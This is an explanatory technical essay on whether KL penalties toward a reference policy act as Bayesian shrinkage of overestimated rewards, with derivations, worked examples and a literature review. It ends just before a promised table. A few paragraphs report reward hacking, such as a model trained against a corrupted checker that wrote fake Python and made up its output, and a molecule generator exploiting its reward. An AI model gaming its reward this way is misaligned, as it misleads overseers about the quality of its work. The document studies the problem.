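# KL penalties toward a reference policy as a correction for overestimated rewards

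## What is reward overestimation, and what does a KL penalty do?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy for what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants helpful answers can't measure helpfulness directly, so she trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. Some answers score higher than they deserve and others lower. Because training favours high scores, it tends to settle on overrated answers, a problem called reward overestimation. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its behaviour before training. This is called a KL penalty because the change in behaviour is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

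Statisticians know a simpler form of the same problem and have a well-understood correction for it. It is much less clear whether the KL penalty is that correction or only resembles it, and the answer affects how strong the penalty should be.

### The optimizer's curse

The simpler form is called the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in a 2006 paper. Suppose an analyst has to choose among n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, but has only an estimate Vᵢ of each value. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that whatever an option's true value, its estimate is right on average. She picks the option with the highest estimate and expects to receive that much, but on average she receives less.

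In a simple example, ten options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates carry independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, according to figures from the 2006 paper reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 1.54 on average and gets 0, even though no single estimate is biased. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, and it keeps growing more slowly as options are added.

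The general proof takes two lines. Let i\* be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

Vᵢ\* − μᵢ\* ≥ Vᵢ\* − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The left inequality holds because μⱼ ≥ μᵢ\*, and the right one holds because Vᵢ\* ≥ Vⱼ. The last term is zero on average because the estimate of option j is unbiased, so the overestimate of the chosen option is zero or more on average. This holds even if the noise is not Gaussian or not independent across options.

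The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ in value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, and the same unit noise, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and her average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The 2006 paper printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to an error in their simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than readers of the original would think. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a mistaken assumption that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect which option is chosen.

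An analyst who overestimates the chosen option can still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is the over-optimistic forecast. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the forecast error from the quality of the choice with an identity: the overestimate of the chosen option equals the gap between its estimate and the value of the truly best option, plus the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing that best option. Among ten worthless options, the forecast is off by 1.54 but the regret is zero.

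A KL penalty in the training objective changes what the system does, so it is useful only if it leads to better choices. A designer who only wanted an accurate forecast of the reward could lower the estimated score and leave the system alone.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a true value, to combine it with a prior distribution by Bayes' rule, and to rank the options by their posterior means. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their prescription at length. In the standard case both distributions are normal. Before seeing any estimate, the analyst believes that true values scatter around a prior mean m with variance τ². Each estimate equals the true value plus noise of variance σ². The posterior density of μᵢ is then proportional to

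exp[ −(μᵢ − m)²/2τ² − (Vᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σ² ],

and its peak, which for a normal distribution is also its mean, lies at

m + λ(Vᵢ − m), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor λ is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains in the posterior mean. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, λ is 1/2. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, λ is 1/10. In the ten-option example, the true values do not vary, so τ² = 0, λ = 0, and every posterior mean is 0, which is correct.

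In a less extreme example, the true values of ten options differ, with variance τ² = 1, and the noise in the estimates has variance σ² = 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of the ten averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. The true value of that option averages half as much, 1.09, which is also the average of its shrunken estimate.

Selecting a winner biases its raw estimate but not its shrunken estimate, which is the posterior mean. The raw estimate is right on average over repetitions of the noise with the true value held fixed, but the analyst chooses knowing only the estimates, not the true values. The posterior mean is right on average given all the estimates, and the choice of a winner depends only on those estimates.

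When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage lowers the forecasts without changing their ranking. When the noise differs, shrinkage can change which option is chosen. For example, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an option with an estimate of 2 and a noise variance of 1/3 has λ = 0.75 and a posterior mean of 1.5. An option with an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 3 has λ = 0.25 and a posterior mean of 0.75, so the first option is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

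All this depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim's notes question where the distributions come from. One option is to estimate them from many past cases, as *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does for product experiments at Meta. Mudd and colleagues point out that the posterior needs no further correction when a company tests many different changes and launches the winners, but does need one when a company tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the favourable results. A constant λ can also shrink estimates for the few truly exceptional options too much, so their method shrinks extreme estimates proportionally less.

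One experiment suggests that the formula can work in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. They scored four rewrites at a time on a small set of tasks, then compared each winner's lead on those tasks with its lead on separate test items. With 16 tasks, the raw lead was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking it by a factor estimated from the run's own data brought the average within 0.6 points of the lead on the test items, though the factor was imprecise in any single run.

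### The penalised objective

In AI training, the "option" is usually a whole pattern of behaviour, called a policy. A policy π is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, so a language model is a policy over texts. The true reward R(y) measures how well output y does what the designer wants, and the proxy reward r(y) is the imperfect measure of R(y) that training maximises. A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgments to provide the proxy reward. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and training penalises the new policy for diverging from it.

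The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, over outputs drawn from the trained policy. Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that produces A with probability 0.9 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. A policy that always produces A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero.

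The training objective is the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The penalty strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. If A has a proxy reward of 1 and B a proxy reward of 0, the objective takes these values:

| Probability of A | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.25 |
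|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | **0.620** | 0.703 |
| 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.808 |
| 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.603 | 0.379 | **0.831** |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.827 |

The bold figures are the true maxima. With β = 1, the best policy gives A, the higher-scoring output, a probability of 73%, up from 50%. With β = 0.25, the probability rises to 98%. Without a penalty, the best policy would give A a probability of 100%, no matter how small A's advantage or how unreliable its measurement.

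The KL divergence is asymmetric, and it rises steeply when the policy favours an output that the reference policy almost never produces. If the policy always produces an output with a reference probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. With β = 0.1, always producing that output beats staying at the reference policy only if the output's proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's average by more than 0.69. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy never produces.

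Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so developers sample many texts from the policy and average their log ratios. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to constrain training on human judgments and reports that most implementations use it as of 2026.

### Errors that stay and errors that average out

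The analyst with ten options chose once. Training scores outputs again and again, and this makes the kind of error matter as much as its size. Write the score that output y receives on occasion t as

R(y) + b(y) + eₜ(y).

Here b(y) is the persistent error, which is the same every time y is scored, and eₜ(y) is zero-mean noise drawn anew at each scoring.

If the unit noise in the scores of the ten worthless outputs is persistent, the best-looking output is overrated by 1.54 on average, regardless of the number of scorings. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging k scorings of each output divides it by √k, so the winner's average overestimate falls to 0.15 after a hundred scorings and 0.015 after ten thousand. Because fresh noise averages out, in the long run selection can favour only the persistent error, b.

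A reward model with fixed weights gives the same text the same score each time, so all its error is persistent, including error that began as chance. If a few careless raters happened to favour long answers, the reward model trained on their ratings consistently scores long answers too high.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Suppose it makes errors at random, accepting bad answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejecting good ones at a rate ρ⁻. The expected reward is then ρ⁺ for a bad answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a good one. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, but good answers still have the higher expected reward as long as ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ < 1.

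In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers and corrupted the checker in several ways. Random flips at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing Python-like code and making up the output, and accuracy collapsed to near zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker and 0.6% with the corrupted one. A checker that accepted answers with the word "Certainly" did less harm, since the model could add the word and still do the sum; accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Training can therefore reinforce a persistent error, but only if the error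 is large enough, and common enough among the policy's outputs, for training to find it.

Fresh noise also reduces accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, though other features of the set-up may account for part of that loss. Some loss is expected. If flips shrink the reward gap from 1 to 0.6 and β is unchanged, the penalty weighs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much relative to the reward, so the policy stays closer to its starting point than the designer intended. This effect comes from the penalty and does not involve overestimation.

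Real checkers resemble the "python" case more than the coin-flip case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticizes most work on robustness for injecting random errors, whereas the errors of test suites in actual use are persistent and specific to the task. Reusing the same tasks can also make an error persistent. Hu and Tang's loops judged every new set of instructions on the same small set of tasks, so a version that happened to suit those tasks kept its inflated score. By the end, the score on a reused set of 16 tasks overstated accuracy on separate test items by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a set of 256.

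More data does not always prevent overestimation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations, in a setting where no assignment rule could raise employment above the level under random assignment. The usual method fits a model to past placements, chooses the placements the model rates highest, and then uses a fitted model to predict the benefit. In the simulation, this method predicted gains of around 60%. The paper also examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions and found that 53 evaluated their results with this type of prediction.

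Their simplest example shows why a second, independent dataset would not have exposed the error. Suppose an outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a dose goes from 0 to 0.9, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over the doses, has a slope of 0.95. It fits well overall, with a mean squared error of about 0.03, but its highest prediction is 0.95 at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. The large errors are limited to a small part of the data near that dose, which is the dose chosen by maximising the prediction. A second dataset drawn the same way would give the same line and therefore the same error.

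A decision-maker who stays close to past practice would spend little time where rewards are overestimated. Some methods for data-driven decisions therefore limit the shift away from the historical policy, a few of them with a KL divergence, and a KL penalty in AI training has the same intuitive appeal. The penalty pulls a policy with a doubtful score toward a reference policy, much as shrinkage pulls a doubtful estimate toward a prior mean. The parallel also has some mathematical support, because the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective J has the form of a Bayesian posterior with the reference policy as its prior. This motivates the conjecture that the KL penalty corrects overestimated rewards in the way that shrinkage corrects doubtful estimates.

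A weak version of the conjecture, that a KL penalty can reduce overestimation, is trivially true. If the reference policy picks evenly among the ten worthless outputs, a huge β keeps the trained policy there, and the average overestimate is 0, compared with 1.54 when β = 0. Any other restraint on selection would also reduce it, as would not training at all. To count as a principled correction, the penalty has to discount outputs whose scores are unreliable, preserve the real part of a high score, and come with a rule that ties β to the noise, as λ is tied to τ² and σ². One obvious obstacle is that shrinkage uses a separate λ for each option, depending on how noisy its estimate is, whereas β is the same for all outputs and σ² doesn't appear in J.

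## In what sense is KL-penalised training Bayesian inference?

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective J has a simple formula. It multiplies the reference probability of each output by an exponential function of the proxy reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This tilted policy has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by a likelihood and rescaled. Whether this match makes the penalty a correction for overestimated rewards depends on what the prior and likelihood describe.

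### Deriving the tilted policy

Written as a single sum over outputs, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is Z · π\*(y), by the definition of the tilted policy. Taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

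The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π = π\*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence from the tilted policy. In the earlier two-output example with β = 1, Z is (e + 1)/2, or 1.859. The formula gives output A a probability of 0.731 and J a maximum of 0.620, as in that example's table. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) reaches the same result by calculus, assuming that rewards have an upper bound and that the policy never produces an output that has zero probability under the reference policy.

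Now take three outputs, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The tilted policy changes with β as follows:

| β | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.1% | 33.0% | 10.9% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 1.38 | 1.11 |
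| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Under the reference policy, the odds of C against A are 1 to 14. With β = 1 the update multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and with β = 0.5 by e⁴, or about 55. Halving β squares every such factor, as a Bayesian would on receiving a second, independent piece of evidence exactly like the first. Statisticians call this tempering. The designer chooses how strongly the evidence counts, whereas in ordinary inference that depends on the data. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

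### The optimality event

In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, the tilted policy is the posterior, and Z is the overall probability of the evidence. The likelihood fits this description least well. A likelihood is normally the probability of some observed data if a hypothesis is true. Here the hypotheses are outputs, and there is no observed data, only a score for each output.

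Control as inference, a line of research that treats choosing actions as a probability problem, assumes the data. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each action a yes-or-no variable for whether it is optimal and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Levine grants that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, also simply choose a likelihood, exp(−ηC), where C is a cost and η corresponds to 1/β. A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this and leaves the tilted policy unchanged, because the constant cancels.

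We can picture the imaginary event as a gatekeeper accepting a draft. Suppose the reference policy in the example above writes 1,000 drafts: 700 of A, 250 of B and 50 of C. With β = 1, the gatekeeper accepts every C, 36.8% of the Bs and 13.5% of the As. That leaves about 95 As, 92 Bs and 50 Cs, in the proportions shown in the table. The tilted policy is the distribution of accepted drafts, whereas a shrunken estimate describes how good an option is.

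Suppose that C is worth 0 and the reward model overrates it by 2. The gatekeeper still accepts every C, since acceptance depends only on the score. Each step of the Bayesian calculation is valid, but the likelihood is wrong, so C gets a share of 21.1% instead of the 3.5% that the correct score would have given it. The expected true reward then equals the probability of B. As β falls, it rises from 0.25 under the reference policy to 0.39 at β = 1, peaks at a β of about 0.76, and drops to 0.08 at β = 0.25. If C's score is accurate, the expected true reward instead keeps rising as β falls. The best β therefore depends on the error in C's score, which no term in the derivation represents.

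The likelihood is sometimes an actual probability rather than a stipulated one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the exponential of the reward is that probability, and the tilted policy is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges all had to approve the text. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive would then pass 35% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass 0.1% of the time. But the reward comes from one fixed classifier, so a small β adds no information and magnifies the effect of any persistent error on the odds.

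Fan is more cautious, calling the tilted policy a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". In a Gibbs posterior, any score can replace the log-likelihood, but someone has to choose its scale. Two papers go further. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* denies that earlier algorithms in this tradition perform genuine statistical inference, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a basic shortcoming in Levine's framing that matters once the reward itself is uncertain.

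### Control as inference and luck

Levine's framework covers whole sequences of actions in an environment that may respond at random. In that setting the equivalence needs a correction, because conditioning on optimality also conditions on good luck. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 10% and −10 otherwise. The gamble is worth −8 on average. If the prior gives both actions equal probability and β = 1, conditioning on optimality gives the gamble a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 2,203, against a weight of 1 for staying put. The posterior probability of gambling is therefore 99.95%, because nearly all the weight comes from the cases where the gamble wins.

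Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and find the policy closest to the posterior under that restriction. The gamble's weight then becomes e⁻⁸ and its probability falls to 0.03%. Finding the closest member of a restricted family is called variational inference, and here it gives an objective like J. So in a random environment, penalised training corresponds to this approximation, and the exact posterior would be worse. When a language model answers a prompt without tools, the only randomness is in its own choice of words, so the problem does not arise.

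It can arise for agents. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the Bayesian reading to steer models whose weights they cannot change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, predict the future reward of each partial run, and repeatedly drop weak runs and duplicate promising ones, so that the surviving runs approximate samples from the tilted policy. On three benchmarks, this method beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat models trained by reinforcement learning. However, it treats the environment's responses as part of the prior, so by Levine's argument its posterior would favour lucky runs wherever those responses are random.

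Levine's tutorial mostly uses a uniform prior over actions. The KL penalty then reduces to a bonus for randomness, since the divergence from a uniform distribution is smallest when the policy is most spread out. Levine notes that this loses no generality, because any other prior can be moved into the reward. Adding β ln π_ref(y) to the reward and using a uniform prior gives the same tilted policy as using π_ref as the prior, so the mathematics does not determine which part of the objective is belief and which is preference.

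### Conservative fine-tuning

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) replaced the uniform prior with a trained model in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, kept a fixed copy as the reference policy, and trained another copy with rewards based on rules from a melody textbook. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence, so c is the penalty strength β. They wanted to preserve the variety of the original music, and they also worried that hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted". They note that an earlier method, G-learning, had penalised divergence from a uniform policy to counter overestimated action values.

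After training, the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. When Jaques and colleagues trained on the rules without a reference policy, the network drifted until its notes were about as likely under the original model as random picks from the 38 possible actions. The penalised versions stayed closer to the original model. The researchers chose c = 0.5 because the results sounded best to them, which is a sensible way to tune a penalty but is unrelated to the amount of noise in the rules.

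In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but an index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 even though the reward included it. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple, carbon-rich molecules scored well on the other measures and that carbon was already very likely under the reference policy. They had also added penalties by hand after seeing that the model could exploit the reward with a one-letter molecule and with long chains of carbon. A KL penalty offers little protection against overestimated rewards for outputs that are already likely under the reference policy.

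### Distribution collapse

Korbak and colleagues brought the Bayesian reading to language models trained on human preferences. Their main argument for the penalty is that it prevents distribution collapse, the tendency of an unpenalised policy to put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. The model's outputs become repetitive and less fluent, and Korbak and colleagues cite examples from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They distinguish this problem from reward misspecification because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

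They also compare KL-penalised training with two alternatives. Reinforcement learning without a divergence term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model to match a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as KL-penalised training. They conclude that the penalised method works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. The comparison supports aiming at a spread-out target distribution, but it doesn't vary the accuracy of the reward, so it can't show whether the penalty corrects reward errors.

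The right β would also depend on whether the penalty is meant to prevent collapse or correct for noise. Without noise, shrinkage doesn't change the reward estimates, but preventing collapse still requires a positive β. That β would depend on how much variety the designer wants, and the argument from collapse gives no reason to raise it as the noise grows. Korbak and colleagues admit that their perspective offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters, the training settings that include β.

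For Korbak and colleagues, the practical advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates defining a target distribution from approximating it. Training can fail at either task. An overestimated reward makes the target itself wrong, so a better approximation brings the policy closer to a flawed distribution. Korbak and colleagues set reward errors aside in their main argument, but they warn that a language model can exploit mistakes in the reward model it is trained against.

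Real training may also stop well short of the target. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the 2022 paper, Korbak writes that training on human feedback amounts to conditioning only "in the limit". Korbak distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that models trained in practice behave like conditioned versions of the reference policy. That hypothesis needs evidence about actual models, because the derivation only establishes where the optimum lies.

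### Is the best action random?

Critics of the 2022 paper objected that a good decision-maker should not act at random. If the reward captures everything that matters, the best policy always produces the best output, so collapsing onto that output is a success. Someone who needs the shortest path through a maze, for example, has no use for slightly longer ones. Where variety does matter, say because a user wants ten different drafts, the critics would build it into the reward by making each draft worth less the more it resembles the others. This seems more direct than keeping the policy close to ordinary web text. On this view, the penalty is a useful hack that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

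Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They acknowledge that a translator may care only about the single best translation, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. In reply to the critics, they suggested that the disagreement depends on what a language model is for. An agent acting in the world may need only the best action, whereas there is a separate reason to keep a model close to human text if it is meant to reflect human knowledge.

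They also argued that a perfect reward is unrealistic and that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Web text already reflects much of what people value, so training only has to adjust the model trained on it, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles web text. Korbak develops this reply in his thesis, where he writes that "we will never be certain if we have the right reward function" and treats closeness to human text as a safety constraint. This constraint could keep a model's behaviour understandable and rule out actions that no person would consider.

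This second reply is more relevant to overestimation than the argument from collapse, which applies even when the reward is perfect. The reply relies on the reward being imperfect, and it also needs an assumption that the derivation does not supply. The prior in the tilted policy is the probability that the reference policy writes a given text, but shrinkage needs a prior over how good the text is. The reference policy's probability can stand in for that prior only if likely texts tend to be better than unlikely ones with the same score. That is plausible when the unlikely text is gibberish that the reward model overrates. It is much less plausible when the likely text is a cliché and the unlikely one is a correct new proof, yet at equal scores the tilted policy still gives the cliché a higher probability.

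## When does the penalty have the same effect as Bayesian shrinkage of rewards?

Bayesian shrinkage would favour a cliché over a proof with the same score only if texts that are likely under the reference policy were better on average, or if the proof's score were less reliable. The reference policy alone doesn't establish either condition.

### Two priors

The reference policy is a single distribution whose probabilities sum to 1, so making one output more likely makes others less likely. Shrinkage needs a separate distribution for each output, over its true reward R(y). Raising the expected reward of one output doesn't require lowering that of another, so all the outputs can be good at once.

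If the reference policy produces three outputs with equal probability, an analyst can't tell from this whether their true rewards are probably near 0 or near 100, whether they probably differ by 1 or by 50, or how noisy their scores are. She needs all of this information to shrink a score, and none of it appears in the KL-penalised objective. Fan notes that this objective has the same form whether the rewards come from human preferences or from a check for correctness.

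Bayesian reinforcement learning does put its prior on rewards. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) proposes an algorithm in which an agent starts with a prior over rewards and over how its environment responds. The agent updates these beliefs as it acts and computes a new policy from them, without any reference policy. Where the agent is uncertain, the algorithm gives the reward estimate less weight, as shrinkage would, but adds a bonus for the uncertainty. The bonus makes sense because the agent can try an unfamiliar action and learn from the result. It would be harmful in training on a fixed reward model, where trying an output again only returns the same score.

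The two kinds of prior can coincide when a question has exactly one right answer. Suppose the reference policy answers "42" 60% of the time and "43" 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, these probabilities are also the expected true rewards. A checker then gives a result that is three times as likely if 43 is right as if 42 is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that 43 is right become 0.4 × 3 to 0.6, or 2 to 1. The tilted policy gives 43 the same odds if the reward for 43 exceeds the reward for 42 by β ln 3.

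The reward in this example measures evidence. A less reliable checker would have a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the noise would reduce the reward gap without changing β. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) shows that, in general, a KL-penalised update is literally a Bayesian posterior only if r(y)/β equals, up to a constant, the log of the factor by which some piece of evidence multiplies the probability of y, and all the probabilities come from a single joint model. Otherwise the update is only "posterior-like". Most reward models estimate how good an output is, and their scores don't have this form. If the penalty acts as shrinkage for them, it must do so for another reason.

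### When all scores are equally noisy

Suppose a designer would want a penalty strength of β₀ even if the rewards were perfect, perhaps to keep the outputs varied. When the scores are noisy, she can maximise the expected value of the true objective. A policy's expected true reward is the sum over outputs y of π(y) times the posterior mean of R(y), so she should replace each score with its posterior mean and keep β₀.

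If every output has the same prior mean m, prior variance τ² and noise variance σ², the posterior mean is λr(y) + (1 − λ)m. The resulting policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp([λr(y) + (1 − λ)m]/β₀).

The term with m multiplies every output's weight by the same number, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is

π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)/β₀) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β₀/λ)).

This is the same distribution as the tilted policy for the raw rewards at β = β₀/λ = β₀(1 + σ²/τ²). In the earlier example, the reference probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5%, and the scores were 0, 1 and 2. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, λ is 1/2, so a designer who would choose β₀ = 0.5 for perfect rewards should use β = 1 for the raw scores. This lowers the probability of the top-scoring output from 51.7% to 21.1%.

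This is the best case for the conjecture, because a single β has the same effect as shrinkage and the designer doesn't need to know m. But if β₀ is zero, β is zero too, however noisy the scores are. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so a designer who only wants the best output should still pick the one with the highest score. Equal noise is therefore a reason to scale up a penalty only if she already wants one for some other purpose.

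The equivalence also requires λ to be the same for every prompt. The prior mean can vary between prompts because it cancels within each one. Suppose β₀ is 0.05 and training mixes arithmetic problems, for which λ is 0.9, with essays, for which λ is 0.25. The right β is then about 0.056 for the arithmetic problems and 0.2 for the essays. Any single β will constrain the policy too much on the arithmetic problems, let it follow the scores too closely on the essays, or both.

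Another simplification is to treat each score as information about only one output. Similar texts tend to have similar true rewards, and a reward model tends to make similar mistakes about them. A full Bayesian analysis would therefore also use the scores of similar texts, and the correction would no longer be a single factor.

### When likely outputs are better on average

Now suppose the analyst expects likely outputs to be better, and sets the prior mean of each output to

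m(y) = α ln π_ref(y) + c.

Here α measures how fast expected quality rises with probability. An output that is ten times as likely as another has a prior mean that is higher by α ln 10, or about 2.3α. With equal prior variances and equal noise, the posterior mean is

λr(y) + (1 − λ)[α ln π_ref(y) + c].

Dividing by λ and dropping the constant does not affect which output is best. Since (1 − λ)/λ = σ²/τ², the best output is the one that maximises

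r(y) + (ασ²/τ²) · ln π_ref(y).

The most probable output of the tilted policy maximises r(y) + β ln π_ref(y). This matches the expression from Bayesian shrinkage when β = ασ²/τ². In this case noise creates a need for the penalty, because β is zero without noise and grows in proportion to the noise variance σ².

In the three-output example, let α = 1 and c = 1, so that the prior means are 0.64 for A, −0.39 for B and −2.00 for C. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, the posterior means are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.00, and the analyst picks A even though it has the lowest score. The formula gives β = 1, and A is also the mode of the tilted policy at that value. If the noise variance is half the prior variance, the formula gives β = 0.5, and both methods rank C first.

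However, the full distributions differ. With β = 1, the analyst always picks A, whereas the tilted policy produces A only 40% of the time. The policy's average posterior mean is therefore 0.25, compared with the analyst's 0.32. The match between the modes is a weaker result than the match under equal prior means.

A single formula covers both cases. If the designer wants a penalty β₀ for other reasons and also believes that likely outputs are better, her ideal policy is proportional to

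π_ref(y)ᵏ · exp(λr(y)/β₀), where k = 1 + (1 − λ)α/β₀.

To obtain it from the raw scores, she can take the tilted policy at

β = β₀/λ + ασ²/τ²,

raise each probability to the power k and rescale. With α = 0, k is 1 and only the first term of β remains. As β₀ approaches zero, k grows without limit and all the probability moves to the mode. In the example with α = 1, λ = 1/2 and β₀ = 0.5, both β and k equal 2. The tilted policy gives A a probability of 56%, and squaring and rescaling raises this to 72%. No choice of β can replace the sharpening step, because the tilted policy always has π_ref to the power of exactly 1.

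Language poses a further difficulty because ln π_ref(y) depends on the exact wording. Suppose a model can express one answer in a single way and another in a hundred equally likely ways, and the two answers are equally likely overall. Each of the hundred wordings has a log-probability that is lower by ln 100, or about 4.6, so the analyst's prior would rate each of them 4.6α worse than the other answer, for no good reason. The tilted policy avoids this error in its overall behaviour, because the hundred wordings together keep the probability they had as one answer. But the penalty matches shrinkage at the policy's mode, which is a single wording, so the error remains there.

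### When some scores are noisier than others

Shrinkage is most useful when scores differ in reliability, because it can then change which output is best. Suppose three outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, and their true rewards have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1:

| Output | Score | Noise standard deviation | λ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
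| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Shrinkage picks B. The tilted policy gives A the highest probability at every β, because the reference probabilities are equal and A has the highest score. Raising β brings the three probabilities closer together but never changes their order. The next table shows the average true reward to expect from each policy, given the scores:

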